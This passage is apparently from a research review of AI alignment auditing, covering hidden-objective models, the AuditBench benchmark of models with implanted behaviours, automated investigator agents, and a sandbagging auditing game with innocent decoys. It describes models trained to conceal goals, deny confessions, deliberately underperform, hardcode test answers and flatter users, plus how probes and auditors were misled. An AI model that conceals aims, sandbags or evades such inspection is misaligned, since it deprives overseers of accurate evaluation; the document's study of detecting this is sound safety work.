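Even a rate of 11.4% would be useful to an inspecting agent that can easily draw many samples, since at least one of 20 samples would be revealing about nine times in ten. But the agent would still have to recognise the revealing sample. And because two models with the same aim and similar training differed so much, a technique that has worked on one such model may be useless on another.

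### A feature that fires when the model exploits a flaw

The model's words no longer revealed much, so Sheshadri and colleagues examined its activations. They used a sparse autoencoder that the company Goodfire had trained on the ordinary Llama model, without the Oxford documents. They added up each feature's activation at the point where the model's reply begins, across all the prompts in their DPO data, and looked through the 20 features with the highest totals.

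One of them, feature 30277, fires on the words in which the model exploits a flaw, such as when it puts a country's population in brackets, adds a needless decimal point, recommends a film or encourages the user to vote. It also fires on passages in the training documents that mention the Oxford study or describe a flaw. The model's behaviours have little in common except that they are on the Oxford list, so the feature is some evidence that a shared mechanism produces them.

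An auditor would have had trouble using this feature. In the original Llama, it fires mainly on scientific and technical text, including chemistry terms, and also on text about machine learning. From those texts, an auditor would have guessed chemistry at least as readily as reward models. Sheshadri and colleagues could recognise the feature's significance because they could compare it with the list of flaws. They ran no auditing game of their own, and they are unsure whether finding the feature would have helped a team uncover the goal.

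An independent follow-up, *43 SAE features differentiate concealment from confession*, used the replication's published data to compare replies that conceal the aim with replies that confess it. It found 43 features that were consistently more active during concealment, but the difference disappeared when the analysis covered the whole conversation instead of only the reply. *When are concealment features learned*, by the same author, reports 3,573 reply pairs and examines four of the features more closely. One is absent from the original Llama, so training seems to have created it. Another accompanies boilerplate self-description, such as an assistant calling itself a helpful AI.

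An honest assistant also produces boilerplate when someone asks about its goals, so a feature that separates concealment from confession well can still be active in a model with no hidden objective. An agent that rejected partners based on such a feature could reject many honest ones, and comparing two kinds of reply from the same model that has a hidden objective cannot show how many.

### Automated auditors

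Human teams can play an auditing game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. In July 2025 Trenton Bricken and colleagues gave the game to AI agents, which can start afresh repeatedly. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes an investigator agent that can talk to the model, search its training data and use interpretability tools. The agent found the hidden goal in 13% of runs under realistic conditions, and often failed because it fixated on an early hypothesis. Pooling the findings of many investigators run in parallel raised the success rate to 42%.

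That gain is smaller than it may seem. If each run had an independent 13% chance of success, at least one of five runs would succeed about half the time. The pooled result was lower than that, so either the investigators tended to fail in the same way or the pooling step lost some correct answers. The researchers had also used this game while developing the agent, so its success rate on an unfamiliar model could be lower.

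Two other agents in the project had different tasks. One received a description of a behaviour and built a test for it, and in 88% of runs the test distinguished models with the behaviour from models without it. The other searched for troubling behaviour of any kind and found 7 of 10 implanted examples, but it produced many transcripts that a person had to review. These figures aren't directly comparable with the 13% because the targets differed, but they fit an observation by Sheshadri and colleagues in *AuditBench* that checking a hypothesis is much easier than coming up with the right one.

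Bricken and colleagues found that interpretability tools and training-data search were key to winning. An AI inspecting an unfamiliar model might have access to its weights but would seldom have its training data. The interpretability result may also have depended on that data. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that sparse autoencoders helped these investigators only when the autoencoders' training data included the Oxford documents, so the tool may have worked largely as an indirect way of searching those documents.

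Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried to remove this dependence with a natural language autoencoder, a pair of language models in which one turns an activation into a short description and the other tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training rewards the pair for accurate rebuilding. The researchers trained it on general text that did not include the Oxford documents, then gave it to an auditing agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6. In a typical successful run, the agent got the model to put chocolate in a recipe, read descriptions of its activations across the reply, and found the behaviour described in some of them as a known reward-model bias. Agents with this tool could identify the cause without access to any training data, which agents with earlier tools could not do reliably. Sparse autoencoders did not help in the same test.

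Of all the results on this model, this one comes closest to what an inspecting agent would need. The tool worked when the researchers trained it on activations from just before the middle of the network, but a version trained on a later layer mentioned individual flaws and not reward models. Its descriptions usually get the theme right but make a substantial number of false claims about details. Training also takes a lot of compute. For an open model with 27 billion weights, the main stage took a day and a half on 16 high-end chips. An agent could not repeat that for every unfamiliar model, but it might reuse one tool across related models, since the researchers saw good transfer between different versions of the same model.

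### Suspicion and the missing innocent model

The teams in the 2025 game did not know the model's hidden aim, but they could infer from taking part that it probably had one. The automated auditors had the same advantage, because Fraser-Taliente and colleagues told them to identify the root cause of the model's misalignment, which presupposes that the model is misaligned. An investigator who expects a hidden aim and sees chocolate in an onion soup recipe will keep asking why it is there. An agent that meets thousands of partners, most of them harmless and all of them a little odd, has much less reason to investigate each oddity.

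The game also doesn't measure the pass rate h, because every team audited a model with a hidden aim. The teams had to name the aim, so they could not win just by saying that every model had one. But nobody knows how often they would have attributed a plausible hidden aim to a model that had none.

The condition on h/m shows roughly how much this matters. If an agent accepts every partner in which it fails to identify a hidden aim, three successes out of four would mean a miss rate of 0.25. With the payoffs used earlier, cooperators in an evenly split population would then need a pass rate above 75% to do better than exploiters. If no more than a third of the population cooperated, even a pass rate of 100% would not be enough. The pooled investigators' success rate of 42% would mean a miss rate of 0.58. Since h cannot exceed 1, h/m would stay below 2, and cooperation would fail in any population.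 An agent could lower its miss rate by also refusing partners that merely looked suspicious, but it would then refuse more honest ones too.

A later game at Anthropic did include benign models. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, gave a human auditor and an automated agent three models trained to sabotage the company and two benign ones. The auditor classified all five correctly, but the benign models had also shown warning signs. The sabotage models were not trained to hide from an audit, so the task was easier in that respect than the 2025 game.

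The figure of three teams in four is very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from about 19% to 99%. Testing more teams would narrow the interval only for this one model, whereas m is a rate across many exploiters with different aims.

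## Fifty-six models with implanted behaviours

Estimating a miss rate requires many models with different flaws. In February 2026, Sheshadri and colleagues released 56 such models as AuditBench, together with an automated investigator. They ran the investigator 16 times on each model with each of 13 sets of tools, 11,648 audits in all, and counted how often it named the hidden behaviour.

### Fourteen behaviours, four ways of training

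All 56 models are versions of Llama 3.3 70B Instruct that play a fictional assistant called PRISM-4. Each has one of 14 behaviours. Some, such as flattering the user, appear in almost any conversation. Others depend on the situation. These include favouring Russia's geopolitical interests in policy discussions, inventing citations when someone asks for sources on AI safety, and inserting messages about AI welfare into text that the model believes will serve as training data.

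The researchers implanted each behaviour in two ways. They trained one version of the model on 6,000 chat transcripts, half showing an assistant displaying the behaviour and half containing ordinary conversations. They trained the other on 40,000 documents about fictional tests that had found the behaviour in PRISM-4.

Many of these models, especially the document-trained ones, admitted their behaviour when asked. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore collected confessions with an automated interrogator and had a language model rewrite them without the admission. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to imitate the rewritten replies. Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO) also trains it away from the original confessions, and produced models that confessed less often than those trained with SFT. Fourteen behaviours, two ways of implanting them and two ways of training against confession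 make 56 models.

The first KTO models also had an accidental flaw. They often continued past the end of their reply and invented the user's next message. The researchers traced this to the training data, where an average of 11.2% of the KTO pairs had a user's message in place of the assistant's reply. They corrected the data, retrained the models and repeated every experiment. The AuditBench figures below come from that corrected edition unless stated otherwise. An agent inspecting an unfamiliar model could easily mistake an oddity like this for a sign of bad intent.

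### The investigator and its tools

The investigator is Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, running as an agent. In all 13 configurations it can chat with the suspect model and set that model's instructions, and in 12 of them it has one other tool. Once it has written 25,000 tokens, it must submit ten predictions of what the implanted behaviour is. The audit succeeds if a separate language model judges that at least one of them describes the behaviour.

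Three of the black-box tools change how the investigator samples from the audited model. Prefilling fixes the first words of a reply, user sampling has the model write the user's next message, and text completion has it continue raw text. Sheshadri and colleagues also built a "scaffolded" version of each, in which a helper model writes up to 100 varied inputs and runs them all at once. A fourth black-box tool, Petri, supplies summaries of conversations that another agent has already held with the audited model.

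The white-box tools include sparse autoencoders and the logit lens, which shows the words a network would predict from an intermediate layer. Two steering tools each add a fixed vector to the model's activations, one to make it more honest and the other to make it respond as it does when a prefilled reply gets it to confess.

The remaining white-box tool is the activation oracle, which Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained to answer open-ended questions. An investigator first records an activation v while the suspect processes a prompt. It then writes a question for the oracle that contains a placeholder token. After the oracle's second layer, the software takes the oracle's own activation h at the placeholder and replaces it with

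h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v/‖v‖,

where ‖h‖ is the length of h. The added activation keeps its direction but takes on the length of h, so activations from different layers all arrive on a suitable scale. The oracle then answers in words, as it would answer a question about a text.

Karvonen and colleagues trained each oracle on about a million examples. The examples were questions about instructions a model had received, yes-or-no questions about a text, and tasks of predicting the words just before or after the recorded activations. All the activations came from the original model, with nothing implanted, but the oracle could still read altered versions of it to some extent. Across 20 models that each hinted at a secret word without saying it, the oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier white-box method. Training an oracle for the 70-billion-weight Llama took 90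 chip-hours, which might well be practical for an agent if many of its partners were variants of the same model.

Activations also carry a lot of information about the surrounding text. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) points out that an oracle may reconstruct that text and answer from it, in which case an investigator could have learned as much by reading the conversation. The secret-word test partly guards against this because the word appears nowhere in the text.

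### Success rates

| Investigator's tools | Audits that named the behaviour |
|---|---|
| Chat alone | 35.5% |
| Chat and scaffolded text completion | 58.0% |
| Chat and scaffolded user sampling | 53.2% |
| Chat and scaffolded prefilling | 51.6% |
| Chat and one of these three tools without scaffolding | 34.5–35.0% |
| Chat and Petri summaries | 30.9% |
| Chat and honesty steering | 22.3% |

The three best results all came from black-box tools, whereas interpretability tools had been among the main reasons Anthropic's earlier agents succeeded in auditing the 2025 model.

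The 58.0% for scaffolded text completion averages very different results. On document-trained models, the tool succeeded in 86.6% of audits after SFT and 82.6% after KTO. Since the four types of model contribute equally to the average, the rate on transcript-trained models must have been about 31%. The tool has a model continue a text, and the document-trained models had learned to write texts about PRISM-4's hidden behaviour, so it probably recovered something close to their training data. An agent could not assume that its partner had been trained on 40,000 descriptions of the partner's own flaw.

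Across all tools, the average success rate was 51.3% on document-trained models with SFT and 22.2% on transcript-trained models with KTO. On the latter, nine of the 12 added tools did worse than chat alone, and none improved on it by more than 2.1 percentage points.

White-box tools helped mainly on the easiest type of model, raising the average success rate from 40.2% with chat alone to 46.9%. That average includes honesty steering, which scored 11 points below chat alone. The other four white-box tools averaged about 51%. Activation oracles and the other steering tool did best, each beating chat alone on eight of the 14 behaviours. White-box tools made almost no difference on models trained on transcripts with SFT. On KTO models, they lowered the success rate by 3.5 points when training used documents and 3.8 points when it used transcripts.

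This loss is surprising because KTO trained the models only to change what they wrote, without targeting their activations. The tools may have depended on the model coming close to confessing. Both steering tools try to change what the model writes, and the others read activations recorded while the model answered general questions about itself, which it had learned to deflect. Whatever the cause, access to the weights helped the investigator least on the models that were best at hiding their behaviours, and a hidden exploiter would presumably be one of those.

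### Two behaviours that depend on the situation

One of the 14 behaviours is expressing scepticism about AI regulation only when the conversation turns to specific legislation. Using chat alone, the investigator found this behaviour in one of 16 runs on the document-trained version with SFT. The investigator had no particular reason to ask about legislation, and the model behaved normally on other subjects.

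With the sparse autoencoder, the investigator found the behaviour in 8 of 16 runs. The tool listed features connected with AI governance, regulation and criticism of government, so the investigator questioned the model about AI policy until it found that the model was more critical of AI regulation than of other regulation. The count was 14 with activation oracles and 15 with either scaffolded prefilling or scaffolded text completion, neither of which used access to the model's internals. The investigator mainly needed to know which subject to ask about, and it could learn this from several quite different tools.

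These counts may overstate how well the tools work, because this model was one of 12 that Sheshadri and colleagues had used to develop them. For example, they chose the threshold for filtering autoencoder features by trying several values on those 12 models.

Another behaviour is closer to that of a hidden exploiter. The model gives only positive feedback to people who say they work at Anthropic, and treats everyone else normally. Chat alone rarely revealed this, and none of the white-box tools helped. Those tools used activations recorded on 50 general prompts, and if none of the prompts came from an Anthropic researcher, the activations may have contained little or no trace of the favouritism. Scaffolded user sampling found the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on the document-trained version and 14 of 16 on the transcript-trained one, both with SFT. The model wrote messages as imaginary users,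 some of whom claimed to work at Anthropic, and the investigator then compared how it treated people from different AI companies.

The success on the transcript-trained version is more surprising, because the researchers had trained it only to reproduce the assistant's side of those conversations. This gives some hope that a model which defects against one kind of partner can reveal which kind. But the investigator still had to notice the clue and test it, and an exploiter's trigger could be much less conspicuous than the name of a well-known company.

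### Why accurate tools did not always help

Sheshadri and colleagues also tested the tools without the investigator. In one test, they gave a tool's output to a language model in a single prompt and asked for ten predictions. In another, they gave a classifier the hidden behaviour and used it to check whether each piece of output pointed towards that behaviour. Some tools that did well in these tests did not improve the investigator's success rate, which the researchers call the tool-to-agent gap.

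Part of the gap arose because the investigator often left the plain tools unused or used them poorly. It never used plain text completion in two thirds of the runs that offered it. With this tool, it succeeded in only about 15% of runs on the behaviours that the scaffolded version reliably revealed in document-trained models. When it had prefilling, it often supplied an opening that the model would probably have written anyway. The scaffolded tools did better partly because the helper model tried many varied inputs without relying on the investigator to think of them.

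Misleading output was a more serious problem, because it could leave the investigator worse off than having no tool. Models under honesty steering often admitted to faults they didn't have, and the investigator spent its time on those. Petri's summaries also distracted it, because most of Petri's standard scenarios involve opportunities for serious sabotage, which few of the 14 behaviours resemble. In runs with the summaries, the investigator questioned the model about a third as often as in runs with chat alone, and in half of them it used those questions to test ideas from Petri, such as self-preservation. The summaries helped it find the tendency to defer to users who are wrong in 41 of 64 runs, up from 17, but it found concern for animal welfare in only 37, down from 60.

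Sometimes the investigator had good evidence and drew the wrong conclusion from it. When given an impossible programming problem, one model writes code that returns the answers the tests expect and presents it as a real solution. The sparse autoencoder found features for the input and output formats of competitive programming, but the investigator then asked general questions about puzzles and code. Another model becomes drastically more cheerful as a conversation goes on. Petri's summaries described this directly, but the investigator mistook it for sycophancy.

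A more capable investigator would probably make better use of the tools, and Sheshadri and colleagues think the gap may narrow as agents improve, so the low success rates don't set a limit on what the tools could achieve. But an agent could not assume it would judge partners as accurately as a tool performs in isolation, since it would have to choose what to examine, ignore false leads and work out what the evidence meant.

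### Traces that narrow training leaves

The AuditBench models could also be easier to read than the partners an agent would meet. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) studied 33 models given extra training on narrow material, such as documents containing false facts about baking cakes. They ran each model and its original version on 10,000 pieces of unrelated web text and recorded the activations for the first five tokens of each text. Then they subtracted the original model's activations from the trained model's and averaged the differences.

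The web texts were not about cakes, but when the researchers converted this average difference for the cake model into words, they got terms such as "culinary". When they added a magnified copy of it to the model's activations and asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist, the model started writing about baking. An agent built on GPT-5 identified the broad subject of the training for 91% of the models when it had this information and up to five exchanges with each, compared with 39% when it had chat alone and up to 50 exchanges.

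Minder and colleagues attribute the traces to overfitting. When every training example is about cakes, a model can reduce its errors by representing cakes whatever text it is given. Removing the difference from the activations made the models worse at predicting their narrow training data and made two of three models better at predicting ordinary web text. Both results fit this explanation. Mixing one ordinary text into the training data for every ten narrow ones weakened the traces considerably. With equal amounts, the agent could no longer reliably identify anything more specific than the broad subject, but the models had also learned the false facts less firmly. Ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects, left few or no detectable traces.

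This could partly explain the AuditBench results. White-box tools helped mainly on the document-trained models. The documents all concerned PRISM-4's hidden behaviour, while half of the transcripts were ordinary conversations. But this cannot be the whole explanation, because the document-trained models with KTO had learned from the same documents, and the tools made auditing those models worse. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that a behaviour acquired less directly could be harder to find than any in their set.

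Another doubt is whether the models are aware of their implanted behaviours. *Did you lie?* (2026), a study of lie detectors, objects that AuditBench verified only that its models show the intended behaviour, not that they hold a corresponding belief. Sheshadri and colleagues take the early confessions as a sign that the models were aware of their behaviour. This is weak evidence for the document-trained models, which could have been repeating what they had read. If a model has a habit but no representation of it, a tool that looks for a concealed belief will find nothing, however good it is.

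Some versions may also show their implanted behaviour so rarely that an investigator could reasonably miss it. Sheshadri and colleagues released a second set of models based on the smaller Qwen3-14B. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) checked 13 of these against criteria fixed in advance. A model had to show its behaviour on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it, and clearly more often than the original Qwen model did. Only seven passed. The main results, however, concern the Llama models, all of which showed their behaviour more strongly than the original Llama.

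### Later tools

Later work has raised the success rate mainly by improving the tools. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) used an adapter, a small set of extra weights that an investigator attaches to a suspect model to make it describe its own behaviour. They trained a single adapter on several hundred versions of Llama, each with a known behaviour, to make all of them report truthfully. They then attached it to the AuditBench models, which had not been used in its training.

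The standard investigator succeeded in 59% of audits with this adapter, 53% with the next-best tool and 44% with the best earlier white-box tool. Those figures predate the correction to the benchmark, so the 59% isn't directly comparable with the 58.0% for scaffolded text completion. Shenoy and colleagues also tried the adapter on the replication of the 2025 model. Over 100 questions, the model's answers revealed 16 of the 52 invented preferences with the adapter and two without it. The answers never mentioned the objective behind those preferences, which was to please reward models.

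The adapter also reports behaviours that a model lacks. When Shenoy and colleagues attached it to the original Llama, many of its reports described behaviours from the adapter's own training set. An agent that trusted such reports would reject partners for behaviours they don't have. The adapter was also less sensitive to behaviours that were in the base model before the adapter was trained. The share of correct reports fell from 22% to 8% for one such behaviour and from 26% to 10% for another.

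Honesty steering has improved the most. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) derived the honesty direction from new examples and changed how the tool applies it. The investigator then found 83% to 91% of behaviours in the document-trained models, compared with 35% to 39% with the original tool. This suggests that the poor results in AuditBench came from how the steering tool was built rather than from steering itself. But the paper did not test the transcript-trained models, on which nearly every earlier tool had performed poorly.

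### Ten guesses and no way to acquit

An inspecting agent has to decide whether to accept a partner, but the AuditBench investigator never makes that decision. It submits ten predictions about every model and succeeds if one is right, even if the other nine describe behaviours the model doesn't have. It cannot answer that a model has no hidden behaviour. An agent that refused every partner it could list ten suspicions about would refuse everyone, and its pass rate h would be zero.

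For a sense of scale, suppose generously that an agent accepts every honest cooperator and wrongly accepts an exploiter only when the investigator fails to name the behaviour. With scaffolded text completion, m would be 0.42. Under the condition on h/m from the first section, cooperators would then do better than exploiters only if they made up more than 72% of the population. On document-trained models with SFT, m would be 0.134, and cooperators would need a share of about 15%. On transcript-trained models with KTO, the average success rate of 22.2% would put m near 0.78, and exploiters would do better in any population.

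The assumption about honest cooperators is the doubtful part. *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) used a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to audit 14 AuditBench models and the original Llama, which had no implanted behaviour. The auditor was not told what was hidden and was allowed to conclude that a model had no hidden behaviour. It reached that conclusion about Llama in 49% and 53% of attempts under two different instructions to Llama, but rarely under a third, which forbade Llama to deny having a goal.

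Many of its mistaken findings were vague, harmless-sounding goals that would fit almost any model. An agent could ignore those findings and accept more honest partners, but it might also miss an exploiter whose aim sounded just as harmless. If it refused partners over every such finding, h would be about 0.5, and in an evenly split population it would need to refuse at least five exploiters in six.

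## A game with innocent decoys

Few of the audits described so far included innocent models. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, ran a game that did. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), one team built five models, two of which deliberately did badly on tests, and another team tried to identify those two. The builders gave the three innocent models harmless peculiarities that might attract suspicion.

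The AI Security Institute's *Why we're working on white box control* defines sandbagging as strategic underperformance during evaluations. Developers use tests of dangerous capabilities to decide what safeguards a model needs, so a model that hides an ability could reach users with too few of them. A sandbagger resembles a hidden exploiter in that both behave differently under inspection than elsewhere. But a sandbagger hides a skill, whereas an exploiter hides a readiness to defect, so a method that catches one may not catch the other.

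### The models and the rules

The builders (the red team) and the investigators (the blue team) each had three or four members. The blue team received the weights of all five models and their results on tasks chosen by the red team. The tasks were reasoning puzzles, coding problems, graduate-level science questions, tic-tac-toe against a perfect opponent, and "capture the flag", in which a model searches a computer system for a hidden piece of text. The blue team had to state how likely each model was to be sandbagging, both on each task and overall.

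Both sandbaggers were password-locked, meaning that they underperformed unless their input contained a secret cue. To prove that a sandbagger still had the skill, the red team had to show that the cue raised its score by at least 10 percentage points on at least one task. An innocent model could score no more than 5 points below the model it was made from, because a larger drop might mean that it had learned to hold back. The red team struggled to meet this second requirement. Baobab, one of the innocent models, lost 11 points on capture the flag as a side effect of training, so the red team had to leave Baobab's results on that task out of the game.

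To win, the blue team had to assign every sandbagger at least a 90% probability of sandbagging and every innocent model at most 50%. A referee also had to rate the evidence for each correct accusation at least 4 out of 7 for clarity. The blue team could compare each model with Llama 3.1 8B, a small model it knew to be innocent, but could not compare the five models with one another. An agent that meets unfamiliar AIs one at a time would be in much the same position.

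The game had two phases. In the first, the blue team had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and use deception probes. In the second, it had another 80 person-hours and could also train the models. It did not learn its first-phase results before the second phase began.

| Model | What it was | Sandbagging probability, phase one | Phase two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagger on many tasks | 25% | 96% |
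| Oak | Sandbagger on capture the flag only | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Innocent, with a habit of using double negatives | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Innocent, but sometimes changed language mid-reasoning | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Innocent, a small model padded to look large | 95% | 95% |

The blue team classified only Oak correctly in phase one. In phase two it was right about Cedar and Maple but no longer about Oak. An accusation counted only at 90% or above. Taylor and colleagues suspect that this rule led the blue team to exaggerate its probabilities, so the probabilities are better read as verdicts than as measures of confidence.

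### How the innocent models came to look guilty

At the end of phase one, the blue team wrote that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar". The red team had built Cedar to look ordinary, and the blue team found nothing suspicious in its transcripts.

The most striking false accusation was against Yew, which the red team made by inserting 300 layers that do nothing into Llama 3.1 8B, raising its apparent size to 73 billion weights. Yew computes exactly what the blue team's trusted model computes, yet the blue team was 95% sure that it was sandbagging. They expected a model of that size to be more capable, so ordinary failures, such as repeating a command that had already failed, looked deliberate. The extra layers misled the blue team much as an added comment defeats a copy-based program. However, the rules forbade the blue team from trying to work out which models the five came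 from.

Baobab did better on the science questions than the model it came from, but an automated agent that read its transcripts reported strong evidence of sandbagging on them. The agent noted that Baobab's accuracy was 49.9%, "almost exactly 50%", and suggested that the model had aimed for a score that would look neither weak nor strong. It also cited sums that were plainly wrong.

The blue team relied most on prompting. It tried sixteen system prompts, including psalms and instructions to do badly. The team reasoned that a psalm should not help an honest model with chemistry, so a model that improved might have been holding back. But innocent models also improved after irrelevant prompts, and different models responded to different prompts, so the trusted model was a poor baseline. Cedar gained less from prompting than Yew did. The researchers later found no significant difference in average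 gain between tasks on which a model was sandbagging and tasks on which it was not.

Maple won or drew 5% of its tic-tac-toe games at first, and 48% after seeing an example of a successful game. The blue team took this as strong evidence of sandbagging. But the opponent always plays the same way, so a model can succeed by copying the moves in the example.

Even the correct verdict on Oak was only partly justified. Because of an 8-point gain from prompting, the blue team estimated a 75% probability that Oak was sandbagging on capture the flag. But the team estimated 92% for the reasoning puzzles, where Oak was not sandbagging.

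An earlier trial game suggests that the decoys' oddities caused many of these mistakes. In that game the innocent models were ordinary published models with no added habits, and the red team made little effort to hide the sandbagging. The blue team cleared all three innocent models, putting each one's probability of sandbagging between 15% and 30%. It also caught one of the two sandbaggers, whose code contained mistakes such as dropping the last row of a table for no reason, but it gave the other a probability of 49%. The automated transcript search still flagged by far the most passages, 73, for an innocent model. An inspecting agent that relied on a raw count of suspicious behaviour would have rejected that model first.

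Taylor and colleagues concede that Maple, one of the decoys, perhaps should not count as truly benign. In one of 3,200 tic-tac-toe transcripts, it took on the role of a melodramatic character called Stein, who threatened to escape from a virtual dungeon and hunt down his captor. Nobody had trained it to do this, and the red team didn't know about it until the blue team found the transcript.

### What the deception probes got right

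In phase one, the probes gave the blue team better evidence than anything else it tried. Cedar's scores were clearly higher than the trusted model's on many tasks, and no other model showed such a consistent rise. After the game, the researchers found that Cedar's scores were also higher than those of the Llama model it came from, and that they fell when the input contained the password. The difference remained after the researchers controlled for whether the answers were correct, so the probes were not merely detecting mistakes. In tic-tac-toe, however, Cedar's scores tended to be higher in games it played well than in games it lost by sandbagging.

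If the blue team had accused only Cedar, it would have classified four of the five models correctly. But it did not trust the probes enough to rely on them, and it had some reason not to. The probes also gave high scores to passages in which Baobab and Oak used double negatives or repeated the options in a multiple-choice question. The red team had chosen these habits partly because it had seen them raise probe scores in other models. It attributed the effect to the grammatical similarity between double negatives and denials. The probes were trained on simple statements by honest and dishonest characters, and whatever distinguishes the two in that data can also appear in the speech of an honest model with an odd style. The blue team could see which words raised the scores, but it had no clean way to remove their effect and see what was left.

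Maple's scores were high for a different reason. The investigators judged whether a score was unusual by comparing it with the model's scores on a small set of harmless conversations, on subjects such as the capital of France. Maple looked suspicious against that set, but not against a larger and more varied one that the researchers used later. An agent inspecting a stranger would need a similar baseline, drawn from conversations in which the stranger was behaving honestly, but it could not be sure which conversations those were.

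The probes did not work at all on Oak. The blue team discovered this by instructing the model to sandbag and finding that the probe scores did not rise, so it avoided being misled. Taylor and Bloom, two of the researchers, say in their commentary *Auditing games for sandbagging paper* that they still don't understand why the probes failed. On Baobab, which has the same habits as Oak, the probes produced false alarms, but the investigators could interpret them.

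Sparse autoencoders, which the researchers tried only after the game, had a similar weakness. Features related to programming errors, hedging and refusal were prominent in both Cedar and Oak. But in the original Llama model, which was not sandbagging, the most active feature on the test tasks related to explaining refusals of unethical requests, although the model had refused nothing. An investigator who saw that feature in an unfamiliar model could easily have mistaken it for evidence of sandbagging. The researchers did not apply autoencoders to the three innocent models in the game, so the method's false-positive rate is unknown.

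### Training on one correct answer

In phase two, the blue team mainly used a simple form of fine-tuning. For each model and task, it chose a question that Claude Opus 4, a stronger model from Anthropic, reliably answered correctly and the model under investigation reliably got wrong. It trained the model repeatedly on Claude's answer to that one question, tested it at several points, and kept the version that did best on the whole task.

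The results below include tests that the researchers completed after the game.

| Model and task | Before | After training on one answer | With the password |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar, reasoning | 75% | 92% | 90% |
| Cedar, capture the flag | 31% | 59% | 58% |
| Oak, capture the flag | 28% | 64% | 41% |
| Baobab, science | 55% | 65% | – |
| Baobab, tic-tac-toe | 28% | 98% | – |
| Maple, tic-tac-toe | 5% | 59% | – |
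| Trusted model, reasoning | 61% | 71% | – |

Training on one correct answer brought both sandbaggers up to at least their full password-unlocked performance on every task where they had held back. The blue team saw Cedar improve sharply on several tasks and raised its probability that Cedar was sandbagging from 25% to 96%. Maple improved little on the tasks it was trained on, and the team lowered its probability that Maple was sandbagging to 49%.

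But innocent models improved too. Baobab gained 10 points on the science questions, so the blue team continued to accuse it. Even the trusted model gained 10 points on reasoning, which made the investigators less confident in the method. Few models use all their ability by default, and a worked example can teach them the expected format or a better approach. Keeping the best of several versions also inflates the measured gain for any model, since some versions will score well by luck.

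Some of the largest gains came from innocent models playing tic-tac-toe, where copying one successful game is enough to beat the predictable opponent. The blue team ran out of time before training any model on that task. This may have helped Maple, because a jump from 5% to 59% would have looked like strong evidence of guilt.

Excluding tic-tac-toe, the score gains are more encouraging than the verdicts. Wherever the password raised a sandbagger's score by at least 10 points, training raised it by at least 17, and no innocent model gained more than 10 from training. A threshold between 10 and 17 points would have separated these sandbaggers from the innocent models. But it would rest on only three combinations of model and task, and one could choose it only by already knowing which models were sandbagging.

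The size of a gain is also weak evidence of how much a model was hiding. Oak gained 36 points on capture the flag, but the password raised its score by only 13, so much of the improvement came from something other than ending the sandbagging. The red team's training had probably damaged Oak's skill at the task, since even with the password Oak scored 15 points below the model it came from.

The blue team missed Oak because it had no time to train models on capture the flag, the one task on which Oak sandbagged. It trained Oak on reasoning and coding instead, and Oak did not improve on capture the flag. This kind of indirect training had worked well on Cedar, whose capture the flag score rose 17 points after training on a single science answer, so the team took Oak's lack of improvement as evidence that it wasn't sandbagging. The team had previously accused Oak, but it lowered its probability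 that Oak was sandbagging from 93% to 49% and cleared it. Training a model on a task where it isn't sandbagging doesn't necessarily affect its performance on a task where it is. An agent trying to expose a hidden exploiter this way would therefore need some idea of when the exploiter defects.

### A small sample and a directly trained behaviour

If a model counts as accepted when the blue team gives it a 50% or lower probability of sandbagging, the pass rate h is the share of innocent models accepted and the miss rate m is the share of sandbaggers accepted. In phase one, the blue team accepted none of the three innocent models and one of the two sandbaggers, so h/m was 0. In phase two, it accepted one innocent model and one sandbagger, so h was a third, m was a half, and h/m was about 0.67. With the payoffs used earlier, h/m has to be above 2 even in the most honest population. The trial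 game also falls short, since its h of 1 and m of a half give a ratio of exactly 2.

Taylor and colleagues stress that ten models and one blue team, which could not play again once it knew the answers, are too few to estimate how often a method works. Someone who tossed a coin for each of the five models in a phase would get two or fewer right half the time, and one or none right 19% of the time, so neither phase shows that the blue team did worse than guessing.

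The three false accusations in phase one are somewhat stronger evidence. A reader that accepted 90% of innocent models, judging each independently, would reject three in a row only one time in a thousand. But the red team had designed these three to attract suspicion. Honest agents looking for partners would have an incentive to drop habits that put partners off, so a reader might accept many more of them. The trial game is consistent with this, but three ordinary models are too few to establish it.

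The sandbaggers' training also limits what the game can show. The red team trained them directly to underperform, so neither model had to work out when to hold back or how to do so convincingly. A model that began to sandbag for its own reasons would probably have to think about both, and an investigator who could read its reasoning might catch it. Taylor and colleagues think Cedar and Oak may therefore have been unrealistically hard to detect. The two models' sandbagging may also have been unrealistically easy to train away, because a model protecting a goal could resist training in a way that a password-locked model does not.

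Taylor and Bloom doubt that the two models knew they were sandbagging. If they didn't, their underperformance was more like a reflex than a strategy, and tools that look for an intention to deceive had less to detect. The probe results on Cedar are weak evidence that it had some representation of such an intention. The sandbagger that the blue team caught in the trial game probably understood more about what it was doing, which may be part of why it was easier to catch. Both sandbaggers in the main game also came from the same Llama model, and every task had checkable answers, unlike much of what an agent would want to know about a partner.

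### Removing a disposition and detecting it

A developer who wants to be sure that no model is underperforming can train all of them on correct answers. The developer doesn't need to know which models were sandbagging, and it does no harm if innocent ones improve too. Detection is harder because it requires telling the two kinds apart. Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend that developers train models this way before testing them for dangerous capabilities, at least where correct answers are available, instead of relying on finding the sandbaggers.

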